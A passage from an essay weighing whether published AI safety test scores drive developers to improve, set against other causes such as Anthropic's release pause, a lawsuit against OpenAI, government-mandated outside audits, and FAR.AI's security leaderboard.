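In November 2026, Anthropic decided to pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic's ranking probably does not explain the decision, because the company already did well in most of the published comparisons, and a developer that cares only about its rank has little reason to improve once it leads. The decision also shows that a company can pause even after weakening a written pledge to do so, as Anthropic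 had by that July.

Lawsuits can produce faster changes. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month. A test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress would probably have recorded some improvement that autumn, and a tester who had recently published a bad score for ChatGPT might have attributed the improvement to that score.

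Government agreements are also beginning to affect the companies that testers name most often. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If these companies' models become more robust in 2027 while DeepSeek's and Mistral's do not, the audits could be the reason.

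The most direct sign that a public test can change a product is still the unspecified fix Meta announced after CCDH and CNN's test. No outsider appears to have checked the fix.

FAR.AI could separate some of these causes by repeating the tests it announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Google and xAI did badly in the first edition and Meta was not included, but all three face the same deadline for outside audits. If FAR.AI has kept its tools unchanged, it could run them on the Meta model that was current in July 2026 and then on all three companies' next models. If Google and xAI improved more than Meta, that would be better evidence that a published score leads developers to improve than anything in the record so far, though with only three companies it would still be far from proof.
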